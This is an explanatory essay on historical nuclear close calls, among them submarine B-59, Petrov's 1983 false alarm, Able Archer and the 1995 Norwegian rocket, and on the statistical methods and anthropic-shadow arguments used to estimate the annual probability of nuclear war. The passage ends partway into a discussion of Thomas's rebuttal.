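# Nuclear close calls as evidence for the probability of nuclear war

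## What is a nuclear close call, and how close did the best-known ones come?

A nuclear close call, or near miss, is an incident that could have led to the use of a nuclear weapon but did not. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Analysts therefore can't estimate the probability of a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states by counting past ones, because there have been none. Some instead study occasions when such a war seems to have been near, and ask what more would have had to happen for it to start.

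*Too Close for Comfort*, a well-known Chatham House report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), examined a set of nuclear close calls and concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, had several times prevented disaster. Whether that is right depends on the details of the incidents, which historians still dispute for the most famous ones.

It helps to separate the ways a nuclear war could start. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish three:

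- **Deliberate attack.** A government decides to strike, with an accurate picture of what is going on.
- **Accidental or unauthorized use.** Safeguards fail, and a weapon explodes or a missile flies without any direction from the country's leaders.
- **Mistaken retaliation.** A government wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack.

Most of the famous close calls concern mistaken retaliation, and many of those begin with a false alarm, in which a warning system signals an attack that is not happening. Weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and a training tape loaded at the wrong moment have all caused false alarms. A false alarm is more dangerous if the country that receives it practises launch on warning, which means firing missiles when an attack is detected, before the attacking warheads land. Such a country may launch before it learns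 that the alarm was false, whereas a country that waits for explosions on its own soil will find out in time.

Several steps lie between a warning signal and a launch. In the American procedure that Barrett and colleagues describe, a report from one sensor system prompts a first conference of operators, who investigate it. If a second system corroborates the report, a higher-level conference follows, which brings in the president only if it has high confidence that the attack is real. Leaders might then have up to half an hour to respond to missiles from another continent, but almost no time if the missiles came from a submarine close to shore. They could also choose to ride out the apparent attack. People use "close call" both for false alarms that operators dismiss at the first conference and for those that reach a president, though these are very different events.

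### Submarine B-59, 27 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. Four Soviet diesel submarines were already on their way to the island. Each carried ordinary torpedoes and one with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The American sailors hunting them did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October they cornered one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades as a signal to surface. It came up that evening. These events are well documented because the destroyers' deck logs survive. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) includes extracts from them. But historians depend on what Soviet officers remembered decades later for anything to do with the torpedo.

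The famous version comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes nearly flat batteries, compartments at 45 to 50 °C, dangerous levels of carbon dioxide and men fainting at their posts. After about four hours of this, there was a blast stronger than the others. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had failed to reach Moscow by radio, lost his temper. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started up above. Savitsky then consulted two officers, the political deputy Ivan Maslennikov and Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

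When this account reached a conference in Havana in October 2002, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world." The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* was one of the news stories that quoted him. Later retellings described a veto, in which Savitsky needed the consent of both officers and Arkhipov refused. Orlov's text describes a consultation but no vote or refusal.

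Arkhipov gave a different account at a Moscow conference in 1997, the year before his death, in response to a 1995 newspaper article that had drawn on interviews with Orlov. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a translation of his talk, places the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. American planes passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and guns firing. He suggested that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it. But the searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, and the captain could not give orders. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the planes were firing past the submarine. Arkhipov mentioned no order to ready a nuclear torpedo and claimed no part in preventing one.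 But he was clearly angry about the article, which he saw as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so his silence is weak evidence that neither happened.

Later testimony confirms the order but does not settle exactly how events unfolded. The National Security Archive (2022) summarized a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines. In Ketov's version, the submarine was on the surface and Savitsky was convinced that he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway because the signals officer and his equipment were blocking it. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

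According to Peace News's retelling of the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, who were both aboard, remembered an order under water, as Orlov did. In this retelling, a second order followed on the surface, and this time Savitsky did get below. The signals officer got stuck behind him, which left Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see an American destroyer flash an apology for the plane's behaviour. Gary Slaughter, an American signaller, remembered sending that apology and remembered the plane dropping blinding flares for its cameras. The flares may explain part of the reported "gunfire". In *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, Drent (2003) had doubted the gunfire because the carrier aircraft named in the first accounts had no machine guns.

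Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ketov was one of those commanders, so either he changed his mind or their summary was too broad. The report that the commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59. The National Security Archive interprets this as a cover-up, which is plausible, but the commanders could also have left out an outburst because it came to nothing.

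The crew would still have had to ready and fire the torpedo, and it is unclear whose permission they needed. Drent gives two incompatible versions of the rules. One required a special order from the minister of defence, while the other let captains fire if the Americans attacked them. The National Security Archive (2012) reports oral instructions to use the weapon if an American attack holed the hull. Accounts also differ on whether Savitsky knew what the practice charges meant. Drent writes that he received the American surfacing procedures by radio, but the commanders said in later interviews that the message never came.

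The captain of a sister submarine, B-130, ordered his torpedo tubes prepared, including the nuclear one, apparently to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the warhead told him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and the captain told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it. If the guard on B-59 would have answered the same way, Savitsky's outburst was much less dangerous than it sounds.

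On balance, the testimony suggests that an order of some kind was given. Savranskaya (2005), who interviewed the surviving officers, went only a little further in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluding that conditions might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Orlov himself thought an accident with exhausted men and failing machines was the greater danger. But few steps seem to have separated a launch from nuclear retaliation. A retired American admiral told Burr that the United States would have responded with nuclear weapons, and its carriers had nuclear depth charges on board.

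### Petrov's false alarm, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Tension was already high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The computer reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

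Petrov was right. According to the journalist Don Sweeney, investigators later concluded that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for a missile launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives three reasons for Petrov's judgment: he expected a real American attack to come as a barrage, not as five missiles; he distrusted the satellites; and the ground radars, which should have picked up incoming missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. He believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack.

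Nobody seriously disputes this account of what Petrov did, but people disagree about what would have happened had he acted differently. The popular claim that he averted a nuclear war is true only if the Soviet Union was ready to launch on a satellite warning, and there are good reasons to think it was not. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb a first strike and retaliate with what survived. In the 1980s they were working toward firing some missiles while an attack was still under way, but this too meant waiting for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In that system, an early warning could at most trigger a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate.

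Petrov was also several steps removed from any decision to launch. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, so he could not have suppressed it. There were at least three more levels of assessment above him: the command of the early-warning forces, the command of the air defence forces and the General Staff. Each had a chance to notice that the radars showed no missiles.

Barrett and colleagues assume in their risk model that Soviet procedures were much like American ones, with leaders able to launch before the incoming warheads landed. They acknowledge debate over whether and when either side had such a policy, and suspect that military planners deliberately encouraged some of the uncertainty to complicate the enemy's calculations. Even if the Soviet Union had such a policy, nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have followed it had Petrov confirmed the attack. Petrov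 could not have known either, so he still deserves the credit he gets for his decision.

Soviet leaders' doubt that the United States would attack may have been another safeguard. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes evidence that this doubt made Soviet officers slow to believe their warning systems. Given the several levels of command, the blank radars and the apparent rule of waiting for explosions, the Petrov incident looks like a serious false alarm that was probably still well short of nuclear war.

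### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff rehearse their decisions and communications. In the exercise's scenario, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. The worry is that Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

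This would be a pre-emptive attack based on a misreading. It differs from mistaken retaliation in the strict sense, because nobody in Moscow would have believed that missiles were already flying, and from a deliberate attack based on accurate information. It also requires different evidence, about what a handful of leaders believed.

The claim began with Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet defector, who pointed to Project RYaN, a Warsaw Pact intelligence programme that looked for signs of a coming nuclear attack. In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, the outgoing head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, claimed that the two sides had only narrowly avoided war. In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence for the White House, found that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was seeking a military superiority that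 might lead to a sudden nuclear attack. The board was more cautious about the exercise itself, writing, as Torigian quotes it, that "the depth of that concern is difficult to gauge." Accounts of a near miss tend to repeat the finding about general fear without the caveat about the exercise.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, makes the fullest case against a near miss. Using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, Miles argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983. It was a research project that nobody trusted, so it was a poor basis for contemplating nuclear war. NATO held similar exercises every year, and Warsaw Pact observers, who knew roughly what to expect, watched this one calmly. Miles also quotes Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, telling the East German security chief in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to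 start a war". Western officials came to believe there had been a near miss, and many documents record that belief, but Miles argues that they could still have been entirely wrong.

Andropov's remarks are mixed evidence. In June 1983 he warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war might come through miscalculation. In February 2021 the State Department published more documents. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, read them as proof that the two sides had come closer to war than historians knew, and that top Soviet leaders had mistaken the exercise for the real thing. They included Perroots's letter, which described Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland going on alert with nuclear bombs loaded on some aircraft. If the letter is accurate, someone in the Soviet command was worried enough to take precautions. But a cautious air force might load bombs because it did not fully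 trust an exercise, and a first strike would have required several more decisions.

Torigian, who finds Miles persuasive, points out that much of the older literature relies on American intelligence papers, which are much better evidence of what Americans thought about Moscow than of what Moscow thought. The same objection applies to the 2021 release. Even the dates that an earlier article gave for the exercise were wrong. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, corrected them using a declassified US Air Force report.

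There is good evidence that the Soviets were anxious in 1983, and parts of their air force were probably on alert, but there is no evidence so far that the leadership was about to attack. Torigian warns against taking too much comfort from this. If Able Archer barely frightened Soviet leaders, we can learn little from it about how they would behave when frightened.

### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

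The last case came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant research rocket from Andøya, off the coast of northern Norway, to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A single missile could be the start of a larger attack if its warhead exploded at high altitude and blinded the radars before the main strike, though it would make little sense on its own against a country with thousands of warheads.

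The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Radar showed within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down in the sea near Spitsbergen.

Yeltsin's own remark does not support the many retellings in which he was minutes away from ordering a nuclear strike. The briefcase lets the president, the defence minister and the General Staff confer and, if they decide to, send an order. Its activation shows that the alarm passed every filter below the president, which is further than Petrov's alarm is known to have gone, but not that anyone proposed a launch. Yeltsin also had reason to dramatize the episode, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and could benefit from appearing alert and in command. Lewis and colleagues class the incident as a "bolt from the blue", meaning that it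 came without a crisis. This probably made it safer, because officers who were not expecting a war had good reason to look for another explanation.

### How anyone can tell what was close

How close any of these incidents came depends on what people who never had to act would have done: the officer guarding B-59's warhead, the generals above Petrov, Andropov's advisers and Yeltsin's defence minister. Because they made no decisions, archives have none to record. Even if historians establish that Savitsky gave an order, they can't observe how the next man would have responded to it.

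The few witnesses had reasons both to play down the B-59 incident and to exaggerate it. The submarine commanders kept it quiet for almost forty years, and Drent suspects that *vranyo*, the Russian art of the tall tale, shaped some of the submariners' memories. By 1997, Arkhipov was the only witness who had spoken about what happened on B-59's conning tower, and he avoided the question people now ask about it.

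Lewis and colleagues list the Cuban submarines, Petrov's alarm, Able Archer and the Norwegian rocket in a single table of near nuclear use. The strength of the evidence varies widely among these cases, and so does the number of steps that remained before a nuclear weapon would have been used. Miles points out that there are so few cases that a change in our understanding of Able Archer changes our view of close calls as a whole. The same is true of the other cases.

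## How are close calls counted and turned into a yearly risk?

There is no agreed list of close calls. Lewis and colleagues counted 13, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*. Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents in *“On the brink”—really?*. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 incidents, perhaps the largest dataset available, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*.

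Lewis and colleagues saw luck in the close calls, while Tertrais saw prudence and described the incidents as ranging from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Both readings fit many of the same events, in which somebody received alarming information and made a sensible decision. They disagree about whether the next person would do the same, and therefore about the escalation probability, the chance that a given close call, or another like it, ends in nuclear war. Baum and colleagues declined to rate how close any of their incidents came to war, because experts disagree too much.

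The length of a list depends heavily on what its compiler counts as a close call. Baum and colleagues include World War II, the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 and terrorist groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, treat the voyage of all four Soviet submarines to Cuba as one case. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, splits the Cuban crisis more finely and lists two other events from the day of the B-59 incident: an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba. So 27 October 1962 could count as one close call or three, though the three would hardly be independent.

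Secrecy leaves every list of close calls incomplete. Barrett and colleagues point out that NORAD, the command that runs American missile warning, has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Sasan Aghlani, who wrote the Chatham House report with Lewis and colleagues, expects that governments are hiding other cases. Stories that depend on a single witness can inflate the count. For years the B-59 story rested mainly on Orlov's memory. Baum and colleagues report one version in which Arkhipov blocked a launch and another in which the submarine never came near to firing, but a list has to count the incident as either one close call or none.

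Recent events are also hard to classify. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) adds Russia's invasion of Ukraine to its list, but a years-long war is a different kind of event from a false alarm that lasts minutes.

### What survival alone allows

Even without a list of close calls, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 limits how high the yearly risk can plausibly be. If the annual probability of nuclear war is a constant *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

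Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. That makes 71 years up to 2026, and an upper limit of about 4% a year. Barrett and colleagues count only the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when the warning systems they model were in place, and get 8%. A higher risk is possible, but we would have needed better than one-in-twenty luck to be here without a war. (Whether survivors can take their survival at face value is a separate problem.)

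The calculation sets no lower limit on the risk. We'd also expect seventy-one years without nuclear war if the yearly risk were 0.1%, or even one in a million. To rule out such low numbers we need other evidence, and close calls are the obvious candidate.

### Hellman's chain

In 2008 Hellman looked for published estimates of how often nuclear deterrence fails, found none, and made his own. He used probabilistic risk assessment, which means estimating the chance of a rare disaster by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. To keep the job manageable he considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his course, sets out the steps:

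1. **Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis.** Hellman found three such events in 50 years: the American missiles in Turkey, Reagan's threat to reimpose a naval blockade on Cuba, and the American missile defence plan for Eastern Europe. That is 6% a year.
2. **A major crisis follows.** This happened once in three, which brings the figure to 2% a year.
3. **Someone uses a nuclear weapon.** Hellman put this at 10% to 50%, giving 0.2% to 1% a year.
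4. **First use grows into full-scale war.** He again used 10% to 50%, for a final range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

The first two steps amount to one piece of evidence. Three potential triggers in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis per three triggers, is one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found six potential triggers instead of three, the rate of triggers would have doubled, the share that became crises would have halved, and the answer would have stayed the same. He later merged the two steps.

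The result depends on one crisis and two guesses. For the first guess, Hellman used the odds members of the Kennedy administration gave for the Cuban crisis. Kennedy put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even." Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, feared he would not live to see another Saturday. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought the odds were about one in a hundred, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, remembered no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

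Hellman discounted Bundy and Dillon because neither knew about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons the Soviets had in Cuba to repel an invasion. This is a fair point, but Kennedy's advisers also didn't know some reassuring facts. According to the same handout, the Soviet leadership ordered its commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons. The participants were also answering slightly different questions, since "war" need not mean nuclear war.

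Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war except Cuba. He would be right if the numbers in the chain were not too high. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later book chapter, he remembers his range for the third step as starting at 1%, which is Bundy's figure. Using 1% would cut the bottom of the final range tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

Hellman's newer argument, in his half of *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), is simpler. He tries to set upper and lower bounds on the risk. He argues that 10% a year is too high, because we'd have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving the last 60 years, and that 0.1% is too low, because it would mean expecting current policies to last about 1,000 years, through ten or more crises as bad as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He concludes that the risk is on the order of 1% a year, or roughly 0.3%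 to 3%. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, told Hellman that he agreed. Vinton Cerf, who wrote the other half, thinks the number is unnecessary, because any positive risk of a global nuclear war is unacceptable.

The upper limit is solid, but the lower one again depends on the escalation probability. If each Cuba-sized crisis has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, fifteen of them have a 79% chance of producing a war, and Hellman is right to find 0.1% a year optimistic. At Bundy's 1%, the chance of war over fifteen crises is only 14%.

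Hellman's argument also does not show why the yearly risk should be "about 1%" rather than just "more than 0.1%". If a major crisis happens once every 66 years and has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk is 0.15% a year. Even a 50% chance gives less than 0.8%. To reach 1%, lesser crises, such as those over Taiwan in 1995–96 and Georgia in 2008, would have to add substantially to the risk. Hellman expects about 100 of these in 1,000 years, but he does not say how likely each one is to end in nuclear war. Having excluded yearly risks of 10% and 0.1%, he takes the middle value, but nothing in his argument favours 1% over, say, 0.3%.

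### A model of false alarms

Barrett and colleagues started from alarms instead of crises. An American alarm can pass through three levels of conference, and only the third brings in the president. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States had between 43 and 255 alarms a year at the first level and either zero or two a year at the second. It is not known to have had any at the third. Among Soviet and Russian alarms, Barrett and colleagues class Petrov's as second-level and the Norwegian rocket as third-level.

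The model lays out the possible paths to nuclear war in a fault tree, a diagram with the war at the top and its causes branching out below. It adds the rates of causes when any one of them is enough, and multiplies the rate of the alarm by the chance of each further condition when several things must happen together. In calm times, war requires a second-level alarm to reach the president and the president to launch. In a crisis there is an extra path, because officers may treat a first-level alarm as serious if they can't explain it before time runs out. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one side mistakes for an attack, though this adds little to the risk.

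Since nobody knows the inputs precisely, each one is a range, and the computer ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The results for mistaken retaliation between the United States and Russia were:

| Assumption | Median per year | Mean per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm in calm times | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

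The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom. Much of this uncertainty comes from the last step, whether a leader launches, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. To estimate the chance of something that has never happened, Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then updated on *n* occasions when the event could have occurred and didn't. The resulting average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2).

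For calm times, the model uses a single case (*n* = 1), the Norwegian rocket, so it assumes, on average, a one-in-three chance that a leader who gets such a warning will launch. For crises it has no cases, and the average is one in two. We can learn very little about Yeltsin or anyone else from these numbers, because they are mostly the starting assumption, slightly adjusted.

Reclassifying a single incident can also change the estimate a lot. Excluding the Norwegian rocket, because nobody is known to have proposed a launch, raises the average chance of launch in calm times from a third to a half. Counting both the rocket and Petrov's alarm lowers it to a quarter. Adding a close call at this step makes nuclear war look *less* likely because it is one more occasion on which nobody fired.

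Something similar happens one step earlier, where the model estimates how often a second-level alarm reaches the president. Barrett and colleagues apply the same rule as if no alarm had ever reached the president, even though they count the Norwegian rocket as one that did. With *r* alarms a year for 37 years, each alarm's average chance of reaching the president is 1/(37*r* + 2). Multiplying this by *r* gives a yearly rate close to 1/37 for any reasonably large *r*. Barrett and colleagues notice part of this effect, which is that the model gives each alarm a higher chance of reaching the president when they assume fewer alarms.

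They note that their first median is about the same as Hellman's 1%. This match offers little reassurance, because they took their crisis rate from Hellman, and his figure is meant to cover every cause of nuclear war while theirs covers only false alarms. They advise readers to trust the trends more than the levels. For example, the median falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to find out that an alarm is false.

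### Why a longer list doesn't mean a higher risk

The same cancellation affects any estimate that relies on counting alone. Barrett and colleagues used a special case of Laplace's rule of succession. Under Laplace's rule, if something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the estimated probability that it happens on the next trial is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Suppose there have been *k* close calls in *T* years, at most one a year, and none led to nuclear war. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a close call next year at (*k* + 1)/(*T* + 2). The same rule puts the chance that a close call ends in war at 1/(*k* + 2), since that has happened zero times out of *k*. The annual probability of nuclear war is the product:

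(*k* + 1)/(*T* + 2) × 1/(*k* + 2)

For any large *k*, (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) is nearly 1, and the product is close to 1/(*T* + 2). With *T* = 71:

| Close calls counted | Annual probability of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 4 (the famous cases) | 1.1% |
| 13 (Lewis and colleagues) | 1.3% |
| 49 (everything Tertrais reviewed) | 1.3% |
| Any very large number | 1.4% |

Finding 45 more close calls raises the estimate of how often they happen, but lowers the estimated chance that any one of them leads to war. The two changes offset each other, so the estimate of yearly risk still depends only on the known number of years without a war.

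Hellman explains why close calls should be informative by comparing each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that came up tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, we should be more worried than if it always dropped flat. I think most people share this intuition, but it is correct only if we can tell from the wobble how likely the coin was to land heads.

A count of close calls gives a yearly risk only once evidence from outside the list sets the probability that a close call escalates to nuclear war. Thirteen close calls in 71 years, each with a 1% chance of escalating, imply a risk of about 0.2% a year. At 10% each, they imply 1.8%. A high escalation probability is believable only for a short list of grave cases. Applying 10% to all 49 of Tertrais's cases gives nearly 7% a year, a rate almost ruled out by the absence of nuclear war so far. A long list full of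 minor incidents needs a low probability.

### Where the escalation probability could come from

These probabilities usually come from expert judgement. Hellman wants to use formal expert elicitation, in which analysts collect experts' probabilities and combine them. This would record the experts' disagreement more precisely, but it wouldn't make them better informed. Kennedy and Bundy lived through the same crisis, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 33 to 50. Unlike weather forecasters, nuclear experts have no record of hits and misses to learn from. Josh Rosenberg, who works on forecasting methods, published a nuclear expert's odds for comparison with those of a team of forecasters, and noted that the expert had given the odds "despite some epistemic reluctance".

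Some of Hellman's own estimates are very rough. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* he suggests about 25% for the use of B-59's torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it. But in Orlov's account, three officers took part in the decision. Hellman reasons similarly about a 1999 confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where the British general Mike Jackson refused an order from the American general Wesley Clark because he feared it would start a fight with Russian troops. One of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman gives 50% as a first guess at the chance that someone else in Jackson's place would have obeyed. Two generals are weak evidence for that figure, especially since one of them is counted because he gave the order.

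War games at least let people make decisions under some pressure. Hellman cites the American game Proud Prophet, which escalated out of control in 1983, an Air Force game in 2004 whose escalation surprised the players and the organizers, and one that General John Hyten described in 2018 as ending in "global nuclear war." These are worrying, but they are a selection of games that went badly. To get a probability, we'd need to know how many games there were in total, and many of the results are secret. Players also know that nobody will die, and organizers may push a game towards nuclear use in order to study it. I think the games are good evidence that escalation can surprise capable people, but we can't infer much from them about how often it would happen.

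The third option is to borrow from industries where near misses are common and disasters sometimes happen. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that crashed in July 2000 after a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Before then, Concorde had had 57 tyre failures, six of which punctured a tank without causing a crash. Applying the zero-event rule to those six punctures would have given a one-in-eight chance of disaster for the next one, which would have been a useful warning.

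But Concorde is a famous example because it crashed. An aircraft with the same record that retired safely would not have been used in the argument. Engineers could also have studied fuel fires on other aircraft, whereas there is no second world with nuclear weapons to study. Hellman suggests looking at failures of ordinary deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War, but leaders in 1914 did not face losing their cities within an hour. A near miss might also make governments more careful, but it doesn't change how tyres behave.

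### Risk that changes from year to year

This last difference is the basis of a broader objection to treating each year's risk as the same and independent of earlier years. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye compares human interactions to loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds on the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962.

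Hellman accepts that the risk has varied enormously. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounts for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. He still considers a constant rate the only practical way to look ahead, because we don't know when the next such month will come. A constant rate works for a long-run average, and the survival limit remains mostly valid if it is applied to the average risk over the period instead of to each year. But if leaders learned from 1962, the past average is too high for today, and if the lessons are fading, it may be too low. Hellman considered this for his 2008 estimate and decided, without much evidence either way, that the two effects roughly cancelled.

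He has since let the rate vary himself. He wrote that before 2022 the world was playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years, a risk of about 1% a year. During the war in Ukraine, he thought it was playing about once a year, a risk of about 17%. Three years at that rate would carry a 42% chance of a major nuclear war. The first three years of the war in Ukraine passed without one, which is mild evidence that his estimate was too high.

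Other recent estimates are lower. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* gives about 0.38% a year, based on the historical record, expert opinion and forecasters' predictions. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, quotes the forecaster Nate Silver's figure of 0.35% for a large-scale nuclear war and finds it not unreasonable, but also calls the odds incalculable. Both figures are near the bottom of Hellman's range of 0.3% to 3%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts and forecasters have all read about the same close calls.

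## Does the fact that we survived bias the record?

Hellman roughly estimated a 25% chance that the B-59 crew would use the torpedo. Suppose ten incidents each had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all ten would be 0.75¹⁰, which is under 6%. Either we were very lucky or 25% is too high. A third possibility is that we were bound to find a record like this one, because people who die in a nuclear war can't count close calls afterward. If that is right, the years without a war are not evidence about the risk, and the upper limit on the yearly risk that we derived from them has no support.

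By ordinary reasoning, 25% is probably too high. If you start out thinking that a 25% and a 2.5% chance of war per incident are equally plausible, ten incidents without a war should leave you only about 7% confident in the higher figure, because that outcome is almost fourteen times as likely under the lower one. The question is whether survivors can validly reason this way.

### The anthropic shadow

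The worry that survival biases the record comes from the study of natural disasters. An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because data can come only from places where someone is alive to collect them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, warned that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, since all observers find that their own species has survived so far. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, expressed a similar worry as a formula. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed the idea and named it the anthropic shadow, the claim that past survival hides the true frequency of events that could have killed all observers.

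Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, in some period of the past. *P* is the chance that it happens and *Q* is the chance that observers survive it. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe is in our past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This is lower than *P* whenever the catastrophe could have killed us. Dividing *P* by it gives what they call the overconfidence factor:

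(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the factor is 5.5. Out of 200 planets, for example, a hundred would have an eruption, and observers would survive on ten of those. Adding the hundred planets without an eruption gives 110 inhabited planets, only ten of which have had one. Their inhabitants would see a rate of 1 in 11 instead of the true rate of 1 in 2. As *Q* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from the past record about the chance of a catastrophe that nobody could survive.

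They mention nuclear war as a possible threat to human existence, but their paper is mainly about natural hazards such as eruptions, asteroids and exploding stars. They also note that it is generally hard to learn about man-made hazards from deep history. Other writers applied the idea to the Cold War. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy undergraduate, does so at length. It treats four incidents as coin flips: B-59, the Norwegian rocket, the 1961 crash in North Carolina of an American bomber carrying two nuclear weapons, and a 1980 explosion in Arkansas that threw a nine-megaton warhead out of its silo after someone dropped a wrench. The chance of four lucky flips is 6.25%. But if there are many worlds, some of them will be this lucky, and because a nuclear war kills most people, most of the living will be in the lucky worlds. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) also lists nuclear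 war among the catastrophes that survivors may underestimate.

### Why survival is evidence of safety

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the bias does not exist. In his version of the volcano model, one person lives in each generation. The volcano erupts before each generation with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack, who lives many generations in, knows *Q* and can tell from the rocks how often the volcano has erupted. Thomas asks whether Jack should use this frequency, uncorrected, as his estimate of *P*, and reaches the answer through a series of easier cases.

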